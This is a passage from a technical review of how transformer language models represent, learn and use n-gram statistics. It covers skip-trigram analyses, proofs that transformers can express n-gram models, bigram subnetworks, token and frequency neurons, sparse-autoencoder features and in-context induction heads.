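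Shlegeris argued that a parameter is understandable only if one can tell what it does without looking at the other parameters or the data. In the four-string example, the first head's high score for B looks pointless on its own, because the head writes nothing when it attends to B. In a more realistic hypothetical example, a head raises the probability of related nouns in news articles but has no effect in computer code, where it attends strongly to programming keywords and writes nothing. Someone who looked only for the largest skip-trigrams would miss how the keywords turn the head off. Shlegeris didn't claim that real models contain such a head.

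Olah also uses data to interpret models, but he worries about explanations that hold only on familiar text. He mainly wants to know whether a model will behave safely in new situations. By analogy, a list of which proteins usually block which can't predict what happens in an unusual mixture, but a table of binding strengths can. He recalled looking only at arithmetic expressions to study how language models do arithmetic. The neat patterns he found did not hold across the full range of training text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things.

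The four strings illustrate both positions. If every string began with A, "C … Q T" would accurately summarize the first head. Once some strings begin with B, the summary is wrong, even though the weights haven't changed. The complete function doesn't depend on the data, but any short description of it does. People will need short descriptions, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 has billions of entries in each table. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of one-layer models to that of someone who can query a large database but can't hold its contents in mind. Olah also noted that calling "keep … in bay" a bug requires the data or some other standard.

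The exchange provides little evidence about how well skip-trigrams approximate trained models. Shlegeris reported that an informal investigation had found the skip-trigram description only moderately good.

Im and colleagues connect a model with its data in a different way, by deriving formulas for the weights early in training. In a one-layer model, attention to a token raises the scores of words that tend to appear later in the same text, along with words that could replace them. In children's stories, for example, "fish" is associated with "pond" and "lake" because they appear in the same texts, and "happy" with "sad" and "excited" because they tend to follow the same words. According to the formulas, the head also attends to whichever earlier tokens best predict the next one. While the formulas hold, one can trace an entry in the tables to the text that produced it, but they probably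 can't explain the tables of a fully trained large model.

### How a transformer can represent any n-gram model

An ordinary 4-gram table solves the four-string problem easily, because it has separate entries for "A C Q" and "B C Q". A transformer can do the same for any n, as Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved. For every n-gram model, they constructed a transformer that gives every string exactly the same probability. They did this in more than one way:

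- **One layer with n−1 heads.** Each head attends to one of the last n−1 positions, so together they collect the whole context.
- **n−1 layers with one head each.** Each layer copies what the position before it has collected, so the record reaches further back with every layer.
- **One layer with one head.** The head packs the recent tokens and their order into a single vector, much as digits make up a number, and a deeper network unpacks them. The numbers in this version need more digits as the text gets longer.

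In each case, a further non-linear step has to combine the tokens into one index for the whole context, and that index selects a row of the n-gram table. Adding up the tokens' separate effects would fail for the same reason skip-trigrams fail on the four strings.

The construction uses a final vector with one entry for each possible context, which means V^(n−1) entries for a vocabulary of V tokens. With 50,000 tokens, a trigram model needs 2.5 billion entries and a 5-gram model needs about 6 × 10¹⁸. Real transformers have vectors with thousands or tens of thousands of entries. Svete and Cotterell note that a much shorter vector could be enough in theory, but its entries might need more precision than a computer can provide. The theorem shows that attention can find the right context, but it doesn't make the table smaller. A real model has to compress the table, and will reproduce it well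 only if the table has enough regularity.

The proofs also use unusual kinds of attention. Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and sparse attention can give some positions a weight of exactly zero, whereas softmax always gives every position some weight. Svete and Cotterell leave the softmax case open but conjecture that softmax transformers can approximate n-gram models whose strings have a finite average length.

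Because a transformer can compute n-gram statistics in several ways, a researcher who finds no set of n−1 heads that each attend a fixed distance back can't conclude that the model has no n-gram statistics. It might gather the same context over several layers. Trained models also don't have to use any of the three constructions. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) points out that heads in the constructions attend only by position, while most heads in trained models seem to respond to meaning. Small models can still learn something like the first construction. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) trained a model on trigram data in which both heads first attended one token back, and one of them later shifted to two tokens back.

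A second attention layer also lets heads use the output of earlier heads to determine which tokens they attend to. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models form induction heads, which rely on this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it.

### Which n-gram models transformers learn

A transformer that can represent an n-gram table may not learn it from training. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, generated random n-gram models, sampled 50,000 training strings from each and compared transformers with smoothed counts. Some of the n-gram models gave every context its own unrelated distribution. Others computed the prediction from vectors for the symbols in the context, so similar contexts had similar continuations.

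The table gives the KL divergence from the true model for n = 6, measured over whole strings, which average about 40 symbols. Lower values are better. "Shared" refers to models that compute their predictions from vectors.

| Symbols | Possible contexts | Counts, arbitrary | Transformer, arbitrary | Counts, shared | Transformer, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32,768 | 3.0 | 67.1 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
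| 12 | 248,832 | 17.3 | 78.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 1,048,576 | 50.4 | 86.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Transformers did badly on arbitrary tables, even with an alphabet of only eight symbols. The training strings contained roughly 2 million symbols, or about 60 for each possible context, which is enough for counting to work well. With a 16-symbol alphabet, there were only about two per context, and counting did much worse too. In an arbitrary table, what follows one context gives no information about what follows any other, so neither smoothing nor a neural network has much to generalise from.

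Shared structure helped the transformers greatly, but counts were still slightly better in these small cases. Transformers did better than counts when the contexts were longer and the alphabet larger. For n = 12 and 256 symbols, the divergence was 34 for transformers and 90 for counts. A simpler neural network did better than both, at 11, but it was given only the last n−1 symbols, which were the ones that mattered, whereas the transformers had to learn to ignore the rest.

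Svete and colleagues also tested a log-linear model, which adds up a separate contribution from each symbol in the context. A one-layer attention-only transformer would compute the same thing if each head attended to one fixed position. The log-linear model did worse than every other model on the arbitrary tables, with divergences of 101 to 118, which fits the argument that such tables require a non-linear combination of tokens. More layers and more heads helped the transformers, and sparse attention helped a little, as the constructions would suggest.

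Natural language is probably closer to the shared case, since words with similar meanings tend to have similar continuations. But some pairings are arbitrary, such as "Barack" and "Obama", which a model couldn't infer from other names. The experiments suggest that these pairings should be harder for transformers to learn than regular patterns, which may partly explain why adding a table of counts still improves a neural model trained on the same text. The random models are far simpler than English, though, and even the largest had only 256 symbols.

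### The last token can be harder than the first

Later work that examined softmax attention directly found more limits on what transformers can compute. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) worked out exactly which sets of strings a transformer can recognise if it uses softmax attention, has fixed numerical precision and gets no information about position. Such a transformer can tell whether one symbol came before another, but it can't always tell which symbol came immediately before a given one.

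The transformer can identify the first symbol of a string because nothing comes before it, but it can't reliably identify the last because a token's representation never includes what comes after it. Li and Cotterell trained models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The best transformer reached 100% accuracy on a task that depends on the first symbol, but only 64.8% on one that depends on the last. On a task defined by which pairs of adjacent symbols occur, the best transformer reached 62.1%. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, reached 100% on all three tasks.

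An n-gram model, by contrast, always has access to the last token but loses access to the first once the text is longer than its context. Under these assumptions, neither kind of model can do everything the other can. The result doesn't rule out using bigram statistics, because a language model predicts from the position of the current token, where that token's embedding is available. In the recognition task, an end marker follows the string, so the model has to retrieve the last token from the previous position. A language model also has to retrieve the previous token to use trigram statistics.

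This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which allowed the transformer to use position and to ignore irrelevant tokens completely. Softmax can only approximate ignoring a token. To put 99% of its attention on one token among 1,000 others with equal scores, a head has to score that token about 11.5 higher than the rest, or about 18.4 higher with a million others. A model with a limited context can produce a large enough gap, and Elhage and colleagues found heads in trained models that attend to the previous token. But a head with a fixed gap puts less of its attention on the target token as the text gets longer.

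A possible remedy is to let some heads see only nearby tokens. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, proved that adding such local attention lets the idealised transformer recognise every set of strings defined by which short sequences occur and how the strings begin and end. The network still needs ordinary attention, because local attention alone would see only a fixed number of recent tokens. In experiments, a one-token window worked best, perhaps because a head with a wider window can tell that a token is nearby but not exactly where it is. Two common ways of encoding position didn't make up for the lack of local attention. Models that combined ordinary attention with a one-token window also had the lowest perplexity on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Even on natural text, transformers seem to benefit from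 direct access to the previous token, which an n-gram model has by design.

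## Where do n-gram statistics show up inside trained models?

Researchers can rewrite a one-layer transformer as tables of tokens, but in a larger model they have to search for n-gram statistics. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) found that less than 0.2% of the weights in the layers of a billion-parameter model, together with its embeddings, can closely reproduce bigram predictions. Other researchers have found individual neurons that respond to one word or adjust the output for overall token frequency. N-gram statistics also affect interpretability tools, so a result that looks like an abstract concept may only reflect a common word.

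### A bigram predictor inside a larger model

Chang and Bergen searched for the relevant weights with a mask, which multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1. The model's own weights stay frozen, so training can only decide which of them to keep. The mask value for a weight is

σ(m / T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

Training adjusts m separately for each weight, while the temperature T falls steadily. At T = 1, an m of 1 gives a mask value of 0.73 and an m of −1 gives 0.27. At T = 0.1, the same two weights get 0.99995 and 0.00005, so by the end the mask has in effect kept or deleted nearly every weight. Training minimises

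cross-entropy(bigram estimates, masked model) + λ × (average mask value)

The cross-entropy is lower when the masked model's predictions are closer to predictions based on the bigram counts, and the other term is lower when the mask deletes more weights. A higher λ therefore gives a smaller subnetwork. The mask leaves the embedding and unembedding matrices and the normalisation parameters in place.

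In every Pythia and GPT-2 model tested, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the best subnetwork's surprisals correlated above 0.95 with the bigram model's, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. The subnetworks' correlation stopped rising at about 10 million active weights regardless of model size, and smaller subnetworks were often nearly as good. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, a subnetwork of 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of the 805 million the mask covered, reached 0.959. Those counts exclude the roughly 200 million embedding parameters, which the subnetwork also requires to make predictions.

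The first feed-forward layer contains more of the bigram subnetwork's weights than any other part of the model. This makes sense, since a bigram prediction depends only on the current token and can be made without attention. Still, by the end of training, 18% of the subnetwork in the largest Pythia model is in attention layers, mostly in the matrices that determine what a head outputs.

The first layer also rotates the network's activations away from the current token and toward the next-token prediction. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's activations to the input embeddings and to the final activations, from which the model predicts the next token. They then measured how far each map rotates the activations. In the largest GPT-2 they tested, the first layer increased the median rotation needed to get back to the current token from 0 to 56 degrees, and reduced the rotation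 needed to reach the final activations from 70.5 to 46 degrees. The bigram subnetworks show a similar change, much larger than that in random sets of weights of the same size.

The subnetwork persists long after the full model has shifted to longer patterns. Chang and Bergen estimate that 500,000 weights in the largest Pythia model could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000, but only 0.919 at the end of training. They suggest that the model partly reuses these weights for more nuanced predictions.

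### What removing the subnetwork shows

When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram subnetwork from a full model, its loss rose sharply and it generated a single token over and over, such as a line break. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, distributed in the same proportions across the parts of the network, had almost no effect.

Chang and Bergen describe the subnetwork as sufficient for bigram predictions, because it makes them when all other weights in the layers are zero, and as necessary for reasonable next-token predictions of any kind. By their own definition, removing a component should ideally remove only the behaviour attributed to it. A model that had lost only its bigram statistics might fail to continue "Barack" with "Obama" but still use the topic of a passage. The actual models lost the ability to make any reasonable predictions, so the experiment shows that they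 depend on these weights, but not that they depend on them for bigram statistics. Every later layer uses the output of the first, so damage to the first layer could ruin predictions of all kinds.

The random comparison also matches only the number and location of the weights, not their magnitude, and a search for useful weights probably picks large ones. Chang and Bergen made a stricter comparison by training another mask to reproduce the full model's own predictions with as few weights as possible. Removing that subnetwork did similar damage. In the largest Pythia, it contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, 15 times the overlap expected by chance, and at very small sizes its predictions correlated better with the bigram model's than with the full model's. Bigram prediction is evidently a good use of a very small network, but the overlap could also arise because both searches find the weights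 that matter most in general.

Another difficulty is that the same search finds subnetworks with some correlation to bigram surprisals even in untrained networks. The table gives these correlations for the best subnetwork found with no penalty on its size. The GPT-2 model is a retrained copy.

| Network | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trained model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
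| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of an untrained model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Subnetwork of untrained layers with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings with no layers | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |

Fully untrained models give weaker subnetworks, but random layers with trained embeddings do about as well as the trained model. Much of the bigram information therefore seems to be in the embeddings, and the mask can produce the rest from almost any large set of weights. Without a penalty, the mask typically keeps about half the weights. Because it can keep or drop each of 805 million weights, the mask can store up to 805 million bits of information about which tokens follow which.

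The sparse subnetworks are better evidence, because a mask that keeps only 1.4 million of those weights can store at most about 15 million bits, so more of what the search finds must already be in the weights. Running the sparse search on random layers with trained embeddings would show how much more, but Chang and Bergen report this comparison only without the sparsity penalty. They also found that the search favours the first feed-forward layer even in an untrained model, so the subnetwork's location is weaker evidence about the effects of training than it seems.

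They also don't claim that a full model first makes a bigram prediction and then refines it. The simplest way to look for such a prediction is to apply the unembedding matrix to an early layer's activations, but this is unreliable. Fitting a linear map first works better, but the map could supply a bigram prediction that the model never makes. In two of the three models in the table, such a map turned the input embeddings alone into predictions with a bigram correlation above 0.9.

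### Neurons that respond to one word

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) looked for n-gram statistics in single neurons of OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The feed-forward step first turns the list of numbers at a position into a longer list, whose entries are called neurons. OPT replaces negative entries with zero, so a neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero). When it is on, it adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the network's state.

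Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated at least 95% of the times one of those tokens appeared. Such a neuron's activation therefore hardly depends on context. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, all in the first half of its layers. Each detector's tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers cover mostly different tokens, and together they cover over 10,000.

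Multiplying a neuron's vector by the unembedding matrix estimates the neuron's effect on the prediction. The neuron for "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", and the one for "title" raises "holder". These effects resemble rows of a bigram table. Over 80% of the detectors also lower the scores of the tokens that activate them, as the "weather" neuron does for "weather". Voita and colleagues interpret this as a mechanism for removing the current token from the network's state to make room for the next one. Lowering the current token's score is also consistent with bigram counts, since few words follow themselves.

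They found similar results for neurons that respond to particular bigrams and trigrams, with a wider gap between large and small models. But the finding may depend on details of the architecture. The 350-million-parameter OPT model normalises its activations at a different point from the others, and its neurons don't show the pattern. Some other neurons respond to position regardless of the text, so no n-gram rule would describe them. In the smallest model, ten of these neurons in one layer together cover all 2,048 positions.

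Voita and colleagues identified the detectors by when they turn on and what they write. They did not test how removing the detectors affects predictions. Their results suggest a more gradual process than the sharp change in the first layer that Chang and Bergen later found in GPT-2 and Pythia. Both findings may hold if the first layer supplies a rough prediction for most tokens and later neurons adjust it for particular words, but nobody has shown this in a single model.

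### Neurons that adjust for token frequency

Overall token frequency shows up in simpler parts of the model. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that a single set of bias parameters near the output of BERT and GPT-2 shifts predictions towards common words. Reducing these parameters by a suitable amount made the generated text more diverse while keeping it fluent.

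A fixed bias has the same effect in every context, but a neuron can vary its effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from the unigram distribution. They first defined a frequency direction, with one entry for each token w in the vocabulary:

v(w) = log P(w) − (average of log P over the vocabulary)

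If a model gives every token the same score, adding v to the scores turns its prediction into exactly the unigram distribution.

Stolfo and colleagues then replaced each last-layer neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed. They repeated this while holding the scores fixed along v. If most of the effect on the loss disappeared, the neuron must have been acting mainly through token frequency. They found such neurons in the smallest GPT-2, the 410-million-parameter Pythia and a larger Pythia model. The 410-million-parameter model's output was closer to the unigram distribution when it was less confident, which makes sense because frequency is a good guess when the context doesn't help.

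One of these neurons moves the output towards the unigram distribution by making common tokens *less* likely, because the model tends to assign them too much probability. Suppose two tokens make up 80% and 20% of a corpus and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting about 0.6 times v from the scores brings the prediction back to 0.8 and 0.2. The neuron's effect supports Michaelov and colleagues' interpretation of their regressions, that models still give common words too much weight at the end of training.

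Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, used the same kind of ablation to find which last-layer neurons matter for rare tokens. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, about 1% of the neurons had much more influence than the trend among the other neurons would predict. No such group stood out for common tokens. The influential neurons tended to activate together, but they didn't form separate clusters or depend on special attention heads. The paper measures influence as the absolute change in loss, so the group may include neurons that make rare tokens harder to predict as well as some that help.

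Token frequency can also affect a mechanism whose task doesn't depend on it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites 2025 research in which attention heads copied rare tokens less well than common ones, although the copying rule is the same for both. It then uses frequency as a controlled variable when searching for circuits (groups of components that carry out a task) to test whether circuits that look different also function differently.

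### Sparse autoencoders and the current token

Most neurons are harder to interpret than the "weather" neuron because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For an activation vector a, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b) + b_enc)

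â = W_dec f + b

where f contains the feature activations, â is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training makes â close to a while keeping most of f at zero. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to say what they have in common.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue that this training favours n-grams. The reconstruction error is averaged over ordinary text, where some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others, so reconstructing the common ones well reduces the average most. The last few tokens also determine much of the activation. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the smallest GPT-2 model's activations on a full context with its activations on only the last few tokens, and found that three tokens generally gave an adequate approximation throughout the network.

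They estimate that 35 to 45% of the features in a widely used set of autoencoders for this model mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. The two groups can overlap. They also labelled the first 21 features in one layer by hand and judged more than half uninteresting, including features for "Pier", "told" and "With". A minority of that layer's features responded to none of the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings.

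Their remedy is to give the autoencoder the current token for free. A tokenized autoencoder adds a lookup table L with one vector for each token t:

â = W_dec f + b + L(t)

Each token's vector starts as the activation the model produces when it reads only a start marker and that token, and training then adjusts it. The features no longer have to encode the token itself, which leaves more of their capacity for what the context adds. This is much like subtracting an n-gram baseline from a model's output, but applied to its internal activity.

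For the smallest GPT-2, tokenized autoencoders matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features, and reached their final accuracy 6 to 10 times faster. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested three layers of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia by replacing each layer's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions. The model's loss rose by 7.6, 8.1 and 15.5% with the ordinary autoencoders, and by 4.5, 5.5 and 12.1% with the tokenized ones. They trained these autoencoders on only 70 million tokens, so the gap might change with longer training.

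Better reconstruction shows how much of the activation depends on the current token. It doesn't by itself show that the features are better, because the table supplies information that an ordinary autoencoder has to encode. The evidence about the features is more direct but limited. Fewer than 5% of the tokenized autoencoders' features responded to any single token presented alone. In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm rated features for complexity on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of autoencoder and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another, but they rated only 20 features from each autoencoder and describe the results as preliminary.

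If the table covers only single tokens, the features still have to represent bigrams and longer phrases. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to n-grams, which they regard as mostly an engineering problem. The hashed tables in Cheng and colleagues' Engram might work for storing the vectors, since they already do something similar inside a language model.

### Describing attention features with rules

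Another approach is to write down the n-gram patterns in an autoencoder's features instead of removing them. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the output of every attention head in the smallest GPT-2 and looked for skip-gram rules, "A … B", that predict when a feature will be active. A and B are features of the head's input. In the first layer they correspond closely to tokens, but in later layers they need descriptions of their own.

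Each rule has an attention score and a value score, which play the same roles as entries in the QK and OV tables but relate features instead of tokens. For each output feature, the method takes the 100 input features with the highest value scores and pairs each with the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. It then ranks these 10,000 pairs, either by their scores or by their estimated effect on a small set of examples. The method predicts that the output feature will be active wherever any of the top pairs occurs.

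Some features can be described with very few rules. The single rule "If … then" accounts for most of the activity of one first-layer feature. Friedman and colleagues found that about 100 rules describe a majority of the features well, though the fit is worse in later layers. A list of 100 token patterns does describe a feature, but a person might find a shorter phrase such as "words about cars" more useful.

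They also found *absence rules*, which reflect the competition for attention in Shlegeris's four-string example. One feature is active when "com" follows "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" has appeared. If it has, the head attends to "twitter" instead, and "twitter" contributes nothing to the feature. Someone who looked only at passages that activate the feature would probably call it a web-address feature and miss the exception. Over a quarter of first-layer features had a potential distractor like "twitter". In a test on first-layer features, adding the distractor to the start of a passage lowered the feature's activation, and adding more copies lowered it further.

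Friedman and colleagues tested each feature's rules on equal numbers of passages that activate it most strongly and random passages that don't activate it. This test is lenient. Suppose a set of rules matches 90% of the active cases and 5% of the inactive ones. About 95% of its matches would be correct on a balanced test, but fewer than 2% would be correct if the feature were active on one token in a thousand. The researchers acknowledge that random passages rarely include near misses, so the test gives more weight to finding active cases than to avoiding false alarms.

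### What an explanation gets credit for

Automatic explanations of features have a similar problem. If a feature is active only on "school", an explanation such as "words about education" will score well, but the high score may mean only that the feature is simple.

This may be why features from untrained networks can score well too, as Heap and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The scores were closest to the trained model's in Pythia-6.9B, the largest model they tested. They fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding. Random layers therefore preserve enough information for an autoencoder to identify a token, as long as the token always has the same embedding.

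Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. The random models' features therefore seem to have mostly detected one or a few tokens. Explanations of these features were accurate, but they described the input text more than anything a network had learned.

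An n-gram control would apply this lesson to individual features. A researcher could make a table of a feature's average activation for each current token in one body of text, then use it to predict the feature's activity in another. Suppose, with invented scores, that the explanation "words about education" gets 0.90 and the table gets 0.88. The explanation may still be correct, but the current token alone predicts the feature nearly as well, so the score gives little reason to think the model represents education as a topic. If the table gets only 0.60, the context must matter. Tables for bigrams and trigrams would then show whether one or two preceding tokens are enough. As with Nguyen's rules, the researcher should choose n before seeing which table fits.

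A feature that passes such a control could still follow a simple rule that skips over words, like "If … then". The control affects only what kind of computation a researcher can claim to have found. Even a feature that fails it may be important to the model, because a network needs to know which token it has just read.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the features a model uses, even if the model is fully trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of autoencoders at random values and found that their reconstructions preserved a model's predictions only modestly less well. A version whose output vectors could move slightly from their random starting points matched fully trained autoencoders and sometimes beat them.

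In ordinary text, a word and the concept it usually expresses tend to occur together, so the best test is a sentence that has one without the other. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a feature meant to detect a change of plan during reasoning. It should respond to "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", but not to "Please wait by the entrance", even though models often write "wait" when they change course. When the researchers removed such cue words from the text, two autoencoders trained on individual tokens detected fewer than 5% of the changes of plan, while one trained on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens detected 66%.

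They also sampled 1,000 features from each autoencoder, all trained on Qwen3.5-9B, and counted those with a consistent meaning that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. For the standard token-level autoencoder, 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% for the one trained on averaged passages. Features with no recognisable pattern fail this test too, so the other 82.8% are not all n-gram detectors. Averaging makes it harder for any one token to dominate, so some of the improvement may come from losing features for individual words that the model does use.

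## What if the model counts in the prompt instead of the corpus?

A language model can also estimate n-gram statistics from its prompt, even for tokens that never occurred together in its training data. A corpus table can't do this, because its counts are fixed before anyone writes the prompt. A prediction that corpus counts don't account for may therefore still be an n-gram prediction, based on counts from the prompt. Belrose and colleagues attribute the late fall in Pythia's loss on n-gram text to this kind of estimation.

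Suppose a prompt consists of four invented words, each a single token:

*wug dax wug blick dax fep wug dax wug blick dax*

The model has to predict what follows the last "dax". So far, "wug" has followed "dax" twice and "fep" has followed it once. The table compares the bigram estimates from the prompt with those from an imaginary corpus in which "dax" occurs 50 times, mostly in articles about how children learn words.

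| Next token after "dax" | Count in prompt | Prompt estimate | Corpus estimate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wug | 2 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| fep | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

### How an induction head counts

A transformer can compute the prompt estimate with two attention heads in different layers. The second is the induction head that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. The process has three steps:

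1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and records that token. Three positions in the prompt now carry a record that "dax" came just before.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, attends from the final "dax" to the positions whose record matches "dax". These contain "wug", "fep" and "wug".
3. The induction head copies the tokens at those positions, which raises their scores as next tokens. If it attends equally to all three, "wug" gets two-thirds of the weight and "fep" one-third, as in the bigram estimate.

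These steps don't depend on which tokens are involved, so the same heads work for words the model has never seen. The first step matters because the embedding of "wug" doesn't indicate which token came before it. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), earlier work showed that a model with one attention layer can do this task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer model.

An induction head can also use partial matches. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what a head computes if it compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position. Each position gets a weight of e^(β × m), where m is the number of matching tokens, and the prediction is the weighted share of each token:

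P(w) = (total weight of positions containing w) / (total weight of all positions)

With k = 2, the head compares "blick dax" with the two tokens before each position. Nine positions in the prompt have two tokens before them. One of these, containing "fep", matches both tokens. Two, both containing "wug", match only "dax", and the other six match neither. The prediction depends on how much each matching token multiplies the weight:

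| Factor per matching token (e^β) | wug | fep | dax | blick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A factor of 1 gives plain token frequency, and a very large factor gives the strict trigram estimate, based here on a single occurrence. Values in between blend context lengths, as interpolation does, except that the blend depends on how many matches the prompt contains instead of using fixed weights. If no position matches both tokens, the head uses the shorter matches, which amounts to backoff. It also counts matches with gaps, like Nguyen's wildcard rules.

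A start marker in the prompt provides another kind of smoothing. If the head always gives the marker some attention, and the marker adds equally to every token's score, the effect is the same as adding a constant to every count. Adding one to each count after "dax" would change the estimates for "wug" and "fep" from 2/3 and 1/3 to 3/7 and 2/7.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of five symbols in which the next symbol depended on the previous two. In one version of the task, contexts that ended in the same symbol tended to have similar continuations. Models trained on this version spread their attention over full and partial matches to the current two-symbol context, and gave more weight to a match on the most recent symbol. A hand-built circuit with two trainable numbers, one for each context position, predicted about as well as the trained models.

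### Training on random Markov chains

In ordinary text, a model can use corpus and prompt statistics together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) removed the corpus statistics by drawing every training sequence from a new Markov chain, here a bigram model with two or three symbols and random probabilities. One chain's probabilities give no information about the next chain's, so the model has to estimate each chain's probabilities from the sequence it is reading.

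Two-layer transformers went through three stages in training. They first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted according to how often each symbol had occurred in the sequence, and after a long plateau switched quickly to bigram estimates. By the end, their attention patterns matched the steps above. One-layer transformers never switched to bigram estimates. On trigram data, models with three heads per layer went through an extra stage, while models with one head per layer did no better than bigram estimates.

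Michaelov and colleagues found a similar order for corpus statistics, but the simpler solution may slow learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where symbol frequencies didn't help, the models learned the bigram solution much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* offers an explanation for the plateaus. Training uses the gradient to find the small changes to the weights that reduce the loss fastest. The paper proves that the gradient is nearly zero when a simplified two-layer transformer computes the estimate for a shorter n-gram than the data requires.

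Suppose "wug" follows "blick dax" 90% of the time and "fep dax" 10% of the time, and the two contexts are equally common. A bigram solution gives "wug" a probability of 0.5 after "dax", which is 0.4 too low after "blick dax" and 0.4 too high after "fep dax". A small change that affects both contexts alike helps in one as much as it hurts in the other. To distinguish the contexts, the model needs a head that retrieves the token before "dax" and a later head that uses it. While both heads are inactive, a small change to either one alone has no effect.

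The proof assumes very long sequences and very large weights, and it doesn't predict how long a plateau will last. It also applies to solutions that match only the token two places back. In the paper's trigram data, that token is as informative on average as the previous one, yet both heads attended to the previous token first. The vanishing gradient can therefore explain why training stalls at a bigram solution, but not why it reached that solution instead of one that uses the token two places back.

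### Matching longer contexts

A transformer can match k tokens by collecting them with k heads, as in Svete and Cotterell's first construction. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) describes a two-layer transformer of this kind, and another that has one head per layer and whose depth grows only logarithmically with k. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that two layers with one head each are enough for any k.

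Like Svete and Cotterell's one-head version, these compact constructions pack the context into one vector. They weight the tokens in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9 and so on, giving the oldest token the largest weight. "Blick dax" becomes three-quarters of the vector for "blick" plus one-quarter of the vector for "dax", and "dax blick" becomes the reverse. The induction head can then compare entire contexts at once. This requires precise weights, and the number of bits per weight has to grow in proportion to k. The paper's proof that training finds an induction head covers only k = 1, in a simplified model. Edelman and colleagues' one-head models never learned more than bigram statistics, which suggests that longer contexts may be much harder to learn than to represent.

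Trained transformers match longer contexts when they have enough layers. *In-Context Language Learning* examined an eight-layer model with one head per layer, trained to continue strings from small invented languages. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token, so together they could supply information about the last two tokens. The head in layer 5, which the researchers call an n-gram head, then attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current pair.

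A small network was given only the unigram, bigram and trigram estimates from the prompt and learned to combine them. The large transformer's predictions were closer to this network's (a variational distance of 0.16) than to the trigram model's (0.21). A two-layer transformer was closest to a bigram model. The attention patterns alone would be weak evidence of counting, but the predictions also support that interpretation.

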